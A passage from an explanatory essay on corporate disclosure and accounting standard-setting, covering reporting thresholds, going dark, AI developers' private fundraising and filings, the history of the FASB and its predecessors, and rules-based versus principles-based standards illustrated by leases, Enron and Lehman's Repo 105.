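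Both explanations can be right, because they fit different companies. A software firm with $20 million in sales that sells itself to Microsoft fits Gao and colleagues' account, and a startup worth $50 billion that stays private for fifteen years fits Ewens and Farre-Mensa's. Outsiders lose more when a company grows large in private, because they see none of its results. When a listed company buys another, the number of reporting companies falls by one, but the reporting duty still covers the acquired business, although readers now see its results only as part of a larger total.

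Lighter reporting rules might bring companies back if the cause is that reporting is too expensive, but they would give up information for little gain if the cause is that private money is too easy to raise. Under its chairman, Paul Atkins, the SEC has proposed lighter reporting to attract companies to the public market. The agency has also made the private market easier for individuals to enter. In March 2025 its staff let companies that advertise offerings under Rule 506(c) treat a large minimum investment, $200,000 for an individual, as good evidence that a buyer is accredited. That August the staff stopped limiting the share of assets that retail closed-end funds could invest in private funds to 15%.

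In September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed letting advisers to regulated funds charge performance fees. It expects this to lead more of them to offer private-market strategies. It also asked for comment on new ways to qualify as an accredited investor, such as holding an accountant's license or passing an exam. Hunter describes a two-hour exam of about 75 multiple-choice questions that would cost around $100 and accredit anyone aged 18 or over for ten years.

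The exam would also affect which companies must report. A company can have up to 1,999 shareholders of record without having to report, as long as no more than 499 of them are unaccredited. A shareholder who passed the exam would no longer count toward the lower limit. A company with 600 shareholders of record, all unaccredited, would ordinarily have to report, but not if 101 of them had passed. Companies that already report would still have to meet the stricter test for leaving, so the change would mostly help those that had not yet started reporting.

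### Getting out, and staying small

A company that has passed the 2,000-holder threshold generally cannot drop its registration until it has fewer than 300 holders of record, as Ward and Smith note. The gap between the two thresholds keeps companies from repeatedly entering and leaving the reporting system. But both tests count only holders of record, so a company with thousands of shareholders can pass the exit test if nearly all of them hold through brokers. It can then "go dark," meaning that it leaves its exchange and stops reporting while its shares continue to trade among dealers.

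In a 2008 paper, Christian Leuz, Alexander Triantis and Tracy Yue Wang found that the number of companies that "went dark", or stopped reporting, surged after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act raised the cost of reporting. Share prices fell sharply when companies announced that they were leaving. Many of the companies were in trouble and wanted to save money. Others seem to have left because the insiders who controlled them wanted less scrutiny, particularly where shareholders had little protection. It is most important to keep this second group reporting, but an exit test based on the number of shareholders does little to stop them from leaving.

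The bulletin-board companies that Bushee and Leuz studied could avoid reporting more easily in 1999, because those that would not file could still trade in the less regulated "pink sheets". Greenstone and colleagues, summarizing the study, report that the decision to leave was associated with a fall of 6% to 25% in a company's market value. The companies were worth about $9 million on average, compared with about $280 million for those that the 1964 law affected most.

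Size probably explains much of the difference between the two episodes. As an invented example, if filing costs $200,000 a year indefinitely and investors discount future costs at 10%, the duty takes $2 million off a company's value. That is 22% of a $9 million company and less than 1% of a $280 million one. The smaller company could reasonably leave even if its managers had nothing to hide. Bushee and Leuz's result is a good argument for a size threshold, although it also shows that an outsider cannot tell whether a company left to save money or to avoid questions.

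A reporting threshold tempts companies to stay below it, as European data show. Under the standard European Union test, a company stays "small", and can publish less, unless for two years running it exceeds two of three limits: €5 million in assets, €10 million in sales and 50 employees. A company with €12 million in sales, €4.8 million in assets and 50 employees exceeds only the sales limit, but hiring one more person would put it over a second. Its managers might put off the hire, find a reason to write down some equipment, or move part of the business to a sister company.

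Darren Bernard, David Burgstahler and Devrimi Kaya looked for this in a 2018 study of European private companies, using earlier versions of these limits. They found too many companies just below the limits and too few just above. Without avoidance, the number of companies should decline smoothly as size increases. In countries where the same limit also triggers an audit, clustering alone can't show whether managers are avoiding publicity or an audit fee. Managers can stay below a limit by tinkering with asset values, which makes the accounts a little worse, or by refusing to hire, which keeps the company smaller.

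### Accounts in return for limited liability

The European companies in that study had no public shareholders. They had to publish accounts because they had *limited liability*, which means that a company's owners do not have to pay its debts. If a limited company fails with assets of £1 million and owes its suppliers £3 million, the suppliers lose £2 million and cannot recover it from the owners. British and European law requires companies to publish accounts in return for this protection, so that people who deal with them can judge the risk beforehand.

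Britain reached this position slowly. In 1907 Parliament allowed private companies to keep their balance sheets off the public register, and it did not fully end that exemption for limited companies until 1967. An unlimited company, whose owners are liable for its debts, still generally doesn't have to file accounts. The European Community adopted the principle for its member states in 1978, but only a small minority of German private companies obeyed until 2007, when Germany began to fine those that didn't file.

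The British rule is harder to escape. A company can avoid the American duty by raising money privately, keeping shareholders' names off its register or going dark, but none of these would exempt it from the British one. Its owners would have to give up limited liability, which few would consider. But the rule also covers a vast number of businesses, many of them too small to interest anyone, so the law has to let small companies publish less. This brings back the size thresholds and the clustering of companies just below them.

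### AI developers

AI companies are the most extreme case so far of companies growing while private. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed its public prospectus in October 2026. That is about as much as all 208 companies that went public in the first half of 2026 raised together. One private round in May raised $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes that the company's shares had no public market before the offering.

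Large private investors can refuse to invest until they have seen a company's accounts. Customers, competitors' shareholders and the public have no such power, and securities law gave them no right to Anthropic's accounts while it was private. SEC staff saw a prospectus well before these groups did. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft, giving it the "option to go public" after the SEC's review. The public version appeared on October 26, just over three weeks before the SEC declared it effective on November 18.

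Going public did not end the private fundraising. Anthropic (2026) reported that the public offering brought in $93.5 billion, including about $2 billion that went to existing shareholders. It also reported that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in an unregistered sale. More than a fifth of the combined total came from this private sale. The public loses little by this, because the company now has to report regardless.

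In *AI*, Parekh (2026) counts SpaceX, which listed in June, among the big AI offerings and says people now expect OpenAI's in 2027. Until a public offering, a listing or the shareholder threshold requires OpenAI to report, it can decide which financial figures the public sees. These American triggers depend on a company's investors, not on how many people use its products or rely on it.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of DeepMind Technologies, Google's AI laboratory in London. DeepMind therefore has no outside shareholders to protect, but as a British limited company it files audited accounts that anyone can read. For 2020 it reported revenue of £826 million and its first profit, about £44 million. All of the revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so the profit depended on prices Alphabet set within its own group.

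## Choosing who writes the accounting standards

Congress gave the SEC the power to decide what companies file and how they prepare their accounts. The SEC could have written a full set of accounting standards itself, but since 1938 it has mostly relied on private bodies to write them, while keeping the power to overrule them.

### The SEC's decision in 1938

Accounting disputes soon bogged down the SEC's first commissioners, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Disclosure or Correction?* They had few agreed standards for settling them, and a company that used a doubtful method could explain it in a footnote without changing the figures. It might, for example, raise the book value of its factory after a generous appraisal and mention the appraisal in the notes. A careful reader could adjust for this, but the balance sheet still showed the higher figure.

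In April 1938 the commissioners voted narrowly to issue Accounting Series Release No. 4 (ASR 4). Under ASR 4, the SEC would consider whether a company's accounting method had "substantial authoritative support". If it had none, the SEC would presume that the accounts were misleading, even if a footnote explained the method. If the method had support but the SEC disagreed with it, the company could keep it and explain the difference in a footnote, unless the SEC had already published its objection. The SEC Historical Society's *Substantial Authoritative Support* calls this an elegant solution, though it left open whose support counted.

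In practice, the American Institute of Accountants, the profession's main association, supplied the support. Carman Blough, the SEC's chief accountant, had argued that the agency had neither the time nor the resources to write standards. The SEC Historical Society's *The Partnership is Encouraged* records other reasons from two later chief accountants. John Burton thought the SEC could be more effective overseeing the work than doing it, and Clarence Sampson thought the system worked because accountants had to follow standards that their own profession had written. The agency also gained some protection, since critics of an unpopular standard would attack its authors first. But in 1939 the SEC's chairman, Jerome Frank, warned that it would step in if the profession proved unwilling or unable to do the job.

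### Two part-time bodies

The institute enlarged its Committee on Accounting Procedure from 8 members to 22 in 1939. All but three were practicing accountants, and they served part-time. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Committee on Accounting Procedure*, the members decided early that a statement of broad principles would take too long, so they dealt with problems one at a time. They issued 51 bulletins in twenty years. Critics called this approach "firefighting" and complained that the committee left companies too many methods to choose from.

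A 1947 bulletin, for example, allowed three ways of costing inventory, as the accounting historian Stephen Zeff notes in *Evolution of US Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) 1929-2004*. Suppose a shop buys a lamp for $10 and later an identical one for $14, then sells one for $20. Its profit is $10 if it counts the older lamp as sold, $6 if it counts the newer one, and $8 if it uses the average cost.

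The institute replaced the committee in 1959 with the Accounting Principles Board, which was supposed to commission research and base its opinions on it. In 1962 the board rejected a study of broad principles as "too radically different" from existing practice, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Accounting Principles Board*. Zeff (2007), in *SEC preempts the Accounting Principles Board in 1965*, calls the decision embarrassing because the board had commissioned the study itself. The board then went back to solving problems one by one.

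### The investment tax credit

The board's first serious political fight was over a tax break. In 1962 Congress let companies subtract from their tax bills a percentage of what they spent on new machinery. Suppose a machine costs $1 million, lasts ten years and earns a $70,000 tax credit. The company saves the same tax however it keeps its books, but it can report the saving in two ways. It can add the whole $70,000 to this year's profit, which accountants call *flow-through*. Or it can treat the machine as having cost $930,000, which raises profit by $7,000 a year for ten years.

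In December 1962 the board chose the second method. The SEC Historical Society's *Investment Credit Fiasco* describes what followed. Industry and government officials protested that companies would have less incentive to invest if the credit could not raise their profits at once. Board members from four of the eight largest audit firms had dissented, and three of them announced that their firms would not follow the board's opinion. In January 1963 the SEC said it would accept either method, and in March 1964 the board gave in. Leonard Spacek, a board member from the audit firm Arthur Andersen, complained in a dissent that neither the board nor the SEC had expressed any concern for the investor.

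The board tried again in 1967 and 1971. Congress ended the argument with the Revenue Act of 1971, under which no taxpayer had to use any particular method for the credit in accounts filed with a federal agency. The companies that wanted flow-through had won, and the board had learned that its opinions had little effect unless both the SEC and the large audit firms supported them.

The board's voting procedure also hurt its reputation. In 1970, so many members had reservations about some part of a planned opinion on accounting for mergers that it might have appeared to lack the required two-thirds majority. The board split it into two opinions so that members could dissent from one and approve the other. The SEC Historical Society's *Accounting Principles Board* lists the resulting criticism among the reasons for the reviews that ended the board.

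### A full-time board

The institute asked a group led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, how to get "better results faster". In *Establishing Financial Accounting Standards*, Wheat, Biegler and colleagues (1972) found four faults in the existing board. Its members kept their other jobs, so outsiders doubted that they were free of pressure from clients. They could not give the work continuous attention. They all had to be certified public accountants, which excluded people with other useful skills. Nobody directed the research closely enough.

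Wheat and colleagues proposed a board of seven salaried, full-time members who would have no other business ties and serve five-year terms, renewable once. The trustees of a separate foundation would appoint them and raise the money. The resulting board, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), has written GAAP since 1973. In December of that year, the SEC announced in ASR 150 that FASB's standards would count as having authoritative support and that contrary practices would not. An audit firm that ignored a standard, as three firms had said they would in 1962, would expose its clients to a presumption that their accounts were misleading.

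| | Committee on Accounting Procedure | Accounting Principles Board | FASB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1939–1959 | 1959–1973 | Since 1973 |
| Members | 22 part-time, mostly practicing accountants | 18 to 21 part-time, mostly from audit firms | 7 full-time for most of its history |
| Who appoints them | Accountants' institute | Accountants' institute | Trustees of a separate foundation |
| Approval | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Five of seven at first, now a simple majority |
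| Money | Accountants' institute | Accountants' institute | Donations and publications, then mainly a levy on companies after 2002 |
| Research | Small staff, often too little study | Separate division, whose main study the board rejected | Permanent staff |

The new board was not independent of the profession at first. The institute chose the trustees, and audit firms paid most of the running costs, according to Accounting Today's *FASB Finally Finds Freedom at 40*. In the 1970s the staff of a Senate subcommittee under Lee Metcalf accused the large firms of monopolizing both the auditing of big companies and the writing of standards. The SEC Historical Society's *Congress Gets Involved* recounts that the staff wanted the SEC to take over writing the standards, but that no legislation followed.

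Companies later sought more influence over the board too. In 1996 an association of financial executives proposed changes to the foundation that the SEC saw as an attempt to give companies control of it. The SEC protected the board using the same power that let it overrule the board. Its chairman, Arthur Levitt, threatened to revoke ASR 150 unless a majority of trustees represented the public interest. The SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board* reports that the foundation complied that July, reserving a majority of seats for the public and users of accounts.

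### Oil and gas

After the oil shortages of the early 1970s, Congress wanted reliable figures on American energy producers. In 1975 it told the SEC to make sure producers followed established accounting practices, and allowed the agency to rely on the FASB. The main difficulty was how to account for wells that found nothing. Suppose a company drills ten wells at $1 million each and strikes oil in two. Under *successful efforts* accounting, it deducts the $8 million spent on dry wells at once and records an asset of $2 million. Under *full cost* accounting, it records all $10 million as the cost of finding the oil and deducts it gradually as it pumps the oil.

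About half the producers used each method. The small ones favored full cost because they believed successful efforts would make their profits lower and more erratic and deter lenders. In December 1977 the FASB nevertheless required all producers to use successful efforts. The small producers won support from members of Congress, the Department of Energy and the Federal Trade Commission, and in August 1978 the SEC overruled the board and allowed both methods.

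The SEC said it preferred a third approach that would count a company's proven oil reserves as assets at something like their current value. Standard Oil of California called the idea "radical, untested and impractical", and the SEC eventually dropped it. The SEC insisted that it still supported the FASB, arguing that the 1975 law had given it a special duty in this case. The SEC Historical Society's *Oil and Gas* points out that the same law had allowed the SEC to rely on the FASB. Producers can still choose between the two methods, so the small companies got what they wanted, and readers still have to adjust the figures before comparing producers.

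### Stock options

A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants the option. Under a 1972 opinion, an option's cost was generally the amount by which the share's market price on the grant date exceeded that fixed price. Companies usually set the two prices equal, so the cost was zero.

The options were still valuable. Suppose a company's shares trade at $20, and it grants its employees a million options to buy shares at $20 in four years. Assume the shares will then be worth either $36 or $4, with equal chances. An employee gains $16 on each option in the first case and nothing in the second. Ignoring interest, each option is worth $8 when the company grants it, and the million are worth $8 million. Spread over the four years the employees take to earn them, that is $2 million a year.

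Ignoring tax, if the company makes $5 million a year before counting the options, it reports $5 million under the 1972 opinion and $3 million if it deducts their value. A competitor that paid its employees the extra $2 million in cash would report $3 million either way. The first company has more cash, but its shareholders may have to let employees buy $36 shares for $20. Accounting Today's *FASB Caves in on Stock Options* describes opponents' argument that deducting the cost could cut reported earnings by as much as half.

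The FASB proposed the deduction in June 1993. Technology companies opposed it, and the six largest audit firms sent a joint letter of concern. Opponents also argued that nobody could reliably value an employee's option, which is a fair objection to a calculation as simple as the one above. The board received 953 identical letters against the proposal, and a memo announcing a rally in Silicon Valley blamed "7 FASB Bureaucrats". In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging the board not to proceed.

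The resolution had no legal force, but Levitt, who had supported the board, feared for its survival and advised it to back down. In October 1995 it issued a standard that let companies put the cost in the notes instead of deducting it from profit. Companies were willing to accept this, which suggests they thought investors paid more attention to the headline profit than to the notes. Levitt later called his advice "the biggest mistake I made", according to CFO magazine.

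The accounting scandals of the early 2000s changed the politics. Some companies began voluntarily deducting the cost of stock options from their profits to look more credible, and the international accounting board was working on a similar standard. When the FASB returned to the subject, the House passed a bill in July 2004 that would have limited the deduction to options held by a company's five highest-paid executives. But a group that included Senators Carl Levin and John McCain wrote in favor of counting all employee options, as PLANSPONSOR's *Congress Weighs in on Both Sides of Options Expensing* reports. The chairman of the Senate banking committee, Richard Shelby, opposed any interference with the board's power to set standards, according to Accounting Today's *Bill threatens FASB's independence*. The House bill went no further, and the FASB, this time with the SEC's firm support,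 required the deduction in December 2004. The project had begun almost twenty years earlier, in the mid-1980s, according to the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options*.

### Fair value in the financial crisis

*Fair-value accounting* means recording an asset at roughly the price it would sell for today. During the 2008 financial crisis, banks held many mortgage-backed bonds whose prices had collapsed. Banks and some academics argued that recording these prices made the crisis worse, because the reported losses reduced banks' capital and forced them to sell more bonds, which pushed prices down further.

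On September 30, 2008, 65 members of Congress asked the SEC to suspend fair-value accounting. The bank rescue law passed three days later allowed the agency to do so and ordered a study, in which the SEC concluded that the method had not played much of a role in the turmoil. Legislators then turned to the FASB. At a House hearing on March 12, 2009, they pressed its chairman, Robert Herz, to change the rules within weeks. Bischof, Daske and Sextroh quote one warning to the board, "If you do not act, we will," in *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?* (2018).

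On April 2, the FASB gave banks more room to disregard prices from forced sales and, by a vote of three to two, changed how they reported losses on bonds. Suppose a bank paid 100 for a bond that now sells for 60, and expects defaults to cost it 10. Previously, if the bank judged the decline to be lasting, it had to deduct 40 from profit. After the change, it could deduct 10 and report the other 30 outside net income if it did not intend to sell the bond and was unlikely to have to. The banks got much of what they wanted in three weeks, while the earlier disputes had taken years.

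### Explanations of the lobbying

Zeff offered an early explanation in a 1978 article on what he called "economic consequences". Accounting standards affect how managers, lenders and governments behave, so people who expect to be harmed will object even if the standard is good accounting. For instance, a small driller might have promised its bank to keep its debts below twice its net assets. If a standard made it deduct the cost of dry wells at once, its net assets would shrink and it could breach the loan terms, so it might drill less. Zeff thought the FASB should decide chiefly on accounting grounds but also openly study such effects. Zeff (2025), in *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards*, recounts 35 cases of political lobbying since the 1940s.

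Also in 1978, Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman argued that managers lobby over accounting standards out of self-interest. Managers usually like standards that raise reported profit, especially if their bonuses depend on it. But a very large company may prefer lower reported profits because high ones attract regulators and politicians. In companies' letters to the FASB on a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation, they found that among companies whose reported earnings would fall, the larger ones were more likely to support the proposal. In a 1979 paper they added that lobbyists want theories that make their self-interest look like the public interest, and that academics supply such theories. Patricia Dechow and two colleagues found support for the self-interest view in the stock-option dispute. The companies that opposed the 1993 proposal tended to be heavy users of options, especially for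 their top executives.

Karthik Ramanna's *Political Standards* (2015) focuses more on who does not lobby. He calls standard-setting a "thin political market", meaning that few people outside the affected companies and their auditors know enough to take part or have enough at stake to learn. If a change in a standard is worth $50 million to each of ten banks and costs each of 100 million savers $5, the savers lose as much in total as the banks gain. But the banks will hire experts and the savers will not, so nobody tells the board about the savers' loss.

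Board members' backgrounds may affect standards even without lobbying. Allen and Ramanna (2010), in *Towards an understanding of the role of standard setters in standard setting*, found that FASB members who had worked in financial services were more likely to propose standards that made accounts more relevant but less reliable, partly because these members tended to favor fair value.

The four disputes do not fit Ramanna's account very well, because each involved elected politicians and public argument. But they are famous because they were so public. If a few companies quietly shaped a technical standard, there might be no Senate vote or rally to draw a historian's attention, so a list of public fights probably understates this kind of influence.

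Bischof and colleagues tested whether politicians in the fair-value and stock-option disputes were serving donors or following their own beliefs. They collected the fair-value statements, campaign contributions and voting records of 139 House members. In October 2008, when the alternative was a government bailout, the most conservative members were the strongest supporters of relaxing the rules. By the following spring Congress had settled the bailout question, and members' ties to the financial industry better explained who spoke up. The stock-option bills showed a similar shift. New supporters of the 2004 version, which let the FASB's rule apply to top executives, had about the same ties to interested companies as earlier supporters but were more liberal. Politicians seem to follow their beliefs when an accounting rule affects something voters care about, and to listen more to industry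 when it does not.

### The case for keeping the work private

Wheat and colleagues considered having a government body write the standards but concluded that a private one should, subject to SEC review. Defenders of this arrangement say that experts who have fixed terms and publish their proposals and reasoning can outlast a change of government or a year of hostility from Congress. CFO reported that Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman who then chaired the international board's foundation, warned in written testimony during the stock-option dispute that standards would lose "consistency, coherence, and credibility" if politicians overrode the experts.

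The stock-option dispute is the best evidence for this defense. The 1995 compromise made companies calculate the cost of their options every year for the notes to their financial statements, which probably made it harder to argue in 2004 that the calculation was impossible. When the politics changed, the FASB had the research and staff to require companies to report that cost as an expense. But its oil and gas standard never became mandatory, and Congress settled the tax-credit dispute by passing a law.

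Having the SEC write the standards would not necessarily have reduced the political pressure. The SEC itself undid the standards on the tax credit in 1963 and on oil and gas in 1978, and its chairman urged the retreat on stock options. In 1994, Congress pressured the SEC, which then pressured the FASB, according to CFO magazine's account of the SEC's relationship with the FASB. Because its budget and leaders depend on politicians, the SEC might have given way sooner if it had been writing the standards itself. But Congress could at least have held it responsible for a standard that favored industry.

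### Who pays, and what the SEC now wants

Until 2002 the FASB got its money from sales of its publications and from donations, mostly from audit firms and companies. Investors gave almost nothing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced the donations with a compulsory fee on companies that issue securities. Each company pays in proportion to its market value, whether or not it likes the board's standards. This made the board less dependent on the people it regulates but more dependent on the government, because the SEC reviews the fee each year.

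In May 2026, the SEC proposed optional semiannual reports. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, Atkins (2026) encouraged the FASB to consider amending its standards for interim accounts so that they would not compel companies to disclose immaterial information. SEC officials also said the board might have to revise references to quarterly filings in its rulebook. The SEC did not order either change, but its recognition gives the board's standards their force.

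FASB chair Richard Jones called it "a fair question" whether the interim requirements should change, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Draws Accounting Board Into Semiannual Reporting Plan* (2026). He also said the existing standards worked for six-month results, because companies report those in their second-quarter filings. Companies may already leave out immaterial items, but Marc Siegel, a former board member, said they often disclose them anyway because that is easier than justifying the omission.

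## Choosing between detailed rules and general principles

Accounting standard-setters must decide how much to leave to the judgment of those who apply a standard. A *rules-based* standard is meant to settle every case in advance, often with a bright-line test, which is based on an exact number or condition. A *principles-based* standard states what the accounts should show and leaves each company to work out what that means for its own transactions. For example, a rule might require a company to record a lease as a debt if the payments cover 90% of the asset's value, while a principle might require this if the lease gives the company most of what an owner would have.

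Under a detailed rule with a numerical threshold, a company knows before it signs a contract how it must report it. Another company with the same contract should report the same thing, and either can cite the threshold if a shareholder sues. But a manager who knows the threshold can also design a contract that just misses it. A principle is harder to get around, though two honest accountants may read it differently and a regulator may later disagree with both.

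Most standards mix detailed rules and general principles. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Schantl and Wagenhofer, 2021) notes that a standard often starts as a principle and then gains bright-line rules and exceptions, because industries lobby for them or auditors want fewer disputes.

### The 90% lease test

Before 2019, American companies could keep many leases off their balance sheets. Under a 1976 standard, a company had to record a lease as an asset and a debt if it met any one of four conditions. *U.S. GAAP Codification of Accounting Standards* lists them: ownership passed to the company at the end of the lease, the company could buy the asset cheaply, the lease ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life, or the present value of the payments (what future payments are worth today) was at least 90% of the asset's value. Any other lease was an "operating"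 lease, and the company mentioned its future payments only in the notes.

Suppose a machine is worth 100 and will last eight years. A company leases it for five years, pays at the end of each year and has no right to keep it. At an interest rate of 8%, annual payments of *p* have a present value of

*p* × (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) / 0.08 = 3.993*p*.

Payments of 22.5 have a present value of 89.8, so the lease stays off the balance sheet. Raising the payments to 22.6 brings their present value to 90.2, which puts the lease on the balance sheet. A company that already has debts of 200 and shareholders' equity of 100 would then report debts of 2.9 times equity instead of 2.0.

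The company may not even need to negotiate a lower payment. If it can justify an interest rate of 8.2% instead of 8%, the payments of 22.6 have a present value of only 89.8. Shops renting space in a mall could avoid the 90% test more easily, because it did not apply if nobody could objectively determine the value of the space. According to *Is Lessee Accounting Working?*, tenants all asserted that valuing part of a building was impractical.

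After the 1976 standard, companies moved from leases they had to record toward operating leases, which they did not have to record, and other kinds of financing. In 1991 Eugene Imhoff and two colleagues estimated that recording the operating leases of seven companies that used them heavily would have raised the companies' debt-to-equity ratio by 191%.

*How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (Lim and Cheng, 2016) describes the standard that replaced this test as one of a series meant to make American accounting more principles-based. Since 2019, public companies have had to record an asset and a liability for nearly every lease longer than twelve months, so both leases in the example now appear on the balance sheet, at 89.8 and 90.2. International standards changed in a similar way that year.

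The old percentages are still partly in use. American companies still sort leases into two kinds, now by asking whether the payments amount to "substantially all" of the asset's value. *Current vs. New Lease Classification Comparison*, a leaflet from the leasing company GreatAmerica, notes that 90% or more is "one reasonable approach". But the classification matters much less than it did, and mainly affects when the cost reduces profit. The expense is 22.5 every year for the first lease, while for the second it is about 25.3 in the first year, falling to 19.7 in the fifth.

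The new standard reduced the incentive to design leases around the threshold, mostly by requiring companies to measure their lease liability rather than determine whether they had one. A slightly smaller payment now produces only a slightly smaller reported liability. The standard did add a bright line at twelve months, but a company that keeps a lease within that limit risks losing the asset when the lease ends.

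### Enron and the 3% condition

Enron, a Houston energy company, invested in projects that took years to earn money. Borrowing openly for them would have endangered the credit rating that its trading business relied on, so Enron often used a *special-purpose entity*, a separate legal body set up for a particular transaction. Enron could leave the entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. That equity had to stay at risk throughout.

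For an entity with assets of 100, an outsider could therefore put in 3 and a bank could lend 97. If the assets lost 10, the outsider would lose 3, and the bank would lose the other 7 unless Enron had guaranteed the loan. Even a structure that met the condition could leave Enron with most of the risk.

The most damaging case did not meet the requirement. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board, traces the case to 1997, when California's public pension fund was leaving JEDI, an investment partnership with Enron. Without a new partner, Enron would have had to add JEDI's debts to its own. Enron helped an employee, Michael Kopper, set up an entity called Chewco to buy the fund's share for $383 million. Chewco raised $240 million from a bank loan that Enron guaranteed, $132 million from JEDI and $11.5 million in equity, or 3% of the total.

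No outside investor would provide the equity, so Chewco's owners borrowed $11.4 million of it from Barclays. The documents called the loans "certificates" and the interest "yield", so that the bank could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues say this was not unusual at the time. But Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, and JEDI supplied it. The cash-backed part of the loans was not at risk, so at most $4.9 million counted as equity, about 1.3% of the total.

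In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997 to include Chewco, JEDI and another entity that had failed the same condition. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

| Year | Net income first reported ($ million) | Reduction ($ million) | Debt added ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 628 |

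This correction came from breaking a rule, although Enron is the usual example of how bright-line rules invite evasion. Because the 3% condition was an exact number, Enron and its auditor could easily establish the breach once they looked closely in 2001. The other condition, control, required judgment, and Powers and colleagues could not say for certain whether Kopper had controlled Chewco or whether his control would have counted as Enron's.

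The 3% figure did do some harm. SEC staff had treated it as a minimum, with the right amount depending on the circumstances, but Enron made it the target. Enron also used entities that supposedly met the condition to hide losses. Some of them, known as the Raptors, contracted to pay Enron if its investments fell in value, but their main asset was Enron's own shares, so they could not pay if the shares fell too. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million in pre-tax earnings.

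### Lehman's Repo 105

Investment banks borrow heavily through *repurchase agreements*, or repos. A bank hands over bonds, receives cash and promises to buy the bonds back, often within days. This is a loan secured on the bonds, so the bank normally keeps the bonds on its balance sheet and records the debt there too.

A standard the FASB issued in 2000 allowed a bank to record a sale instead if it had given up control of the bonds. A bank that had promised to buy them back still had control if it held enough cash to cover "substantially all" of the cost of replacing them. The FASB said this phrase required judgment, but that a bank typically kept control if the bonds were worth between 98% and 102% of the cash. It said other arrangements typically fell well outside the guideline.

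Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, treated those examples as a bright line. In deals it called Repo 105, it handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, though the lenders did not usually ask for the extra bonds. Since $100 would not buy $105 of replacement bonds, Lehman concluded that it had given up control and recorded a sale. It also recorded a $5 asset for its right to buy the bonds back for less than they were worth.

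Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000, debts of 950 and equity of 50, so its assets are 20 times its equity. It hands over bonds worth 105 for 100 in cash and uses the cash to repay other debts. With an ordinary repo, a new debt of 100 replaces the old one and the ratio stays at 20. With Repo 105, the bank removes the bonds from its balance sheet, records the 5 difference as an asset, and reports no new debt. It then shows assets of 900 and debts of 850, and its ratio falls to 18. A few days into the next quarter, it borrows the money to buy the bonds back.

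At the end of the second quarter of 2008, Lehman used Repo 105 to remove $50.4 billion of bonds from its balance sheet. It reported net assets of 12.1 times its equity, by its own measure. Without Repo 105, the figure would have been 13.9. Lehman's auditor treated a change of 0.1 in this ratio as material, according to the auditor's working papers.

Lehman also needed a lawyer's opinion that its Repo 105 deals were true sales. It could not get one under American law, so it got one from a London law firm under English law. It then sent its American subsidiaries' bonds through its London subsidiary. It is still unclear whether the deals technically met the standard. But Lehman's filings described its repos as loans and never mentioned Repo 105, so investors could be misled even if each entry was correct. In 2011 the FASB removed the test of whether a bank had enough cash to replace the bonds.

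### How managers and auditors behave

The best evidence on how managers use precise and vague standards comes from auditors. For *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one large firm to recall clients' attempts to manage earnings, or steer reported profit toward a desired figure. The auditors described 515 attempts. Managers tended to design transactions to fit precise standards, while under vague standards they tended to argue for a convenient judgment without changing the transaction. Auditors were less likely to insist on a correction in these two situations than in others. They required corrections in 44% of all cases, more often when the amount was material or the client was small.

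So companies could get around vague standards too, and large clients seem to have got away with more. But the survey covers only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, and a well-designed transaction may be harder to notice than a doubtful estimate.

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis tested the difference directly in two experiments with chief financial officers, reported in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011). Officers who used the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively. They also agreed with each other more, which is surprising because comparability is supposed to be the main advantage of rules. A strong audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the accounts, restrained officers who used the precise standard but made no difference to the others. But an experiment cannot fully reproduce the pressure on an officer whose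 bonus or loan terms depend on the answer.

Results from actual accounts are more mixed. In *Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes* (2017), Folsom, Hribar and colleagues scored companies by how much their accounts relied on principles-based standards. On average, companies that relied more on principles reported earnings that were more informative and better predicted future cash flows. But managers used the extra discretion to manage earnings when their companies were near bankruptcy, selling shares, growing fast or close to an earnings target, which are some of the times when investors most need accurate figures.

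### Protection in court

Lawyers and accountants used to disagree about whether detailed rules protect companies from lawsuits or give shareholders a "roadmap" for winning them. *Rules-Based Accounting Standards and Litigation* (Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler, 2012) found that detailed rules were associated with fewer shareholder class actions but not with their outcomes.

The study covered 353 suits from 1996 to 2005, and in 189 of them the company had corrected its earnings. Mergenthaler explains in University of Iowa's *Study finds rules-based accounting standards shield firms from litigation* (2013) that a company can plausibly say it broke a complicated rule by innocent mistake. Where the company had not corrected its earnings, shareholders tended to allege breaches of principles, because they had no specific evidence of a broken rule.

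This protection may be one reason American standards are so detailed. *Explaining Rules-Based Characteristics in U.S. GAAP* (Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler, 2016) tested five explanations for why standards become rules-based and found that the risk of lawsuits and the complexity of the subject fitted best.

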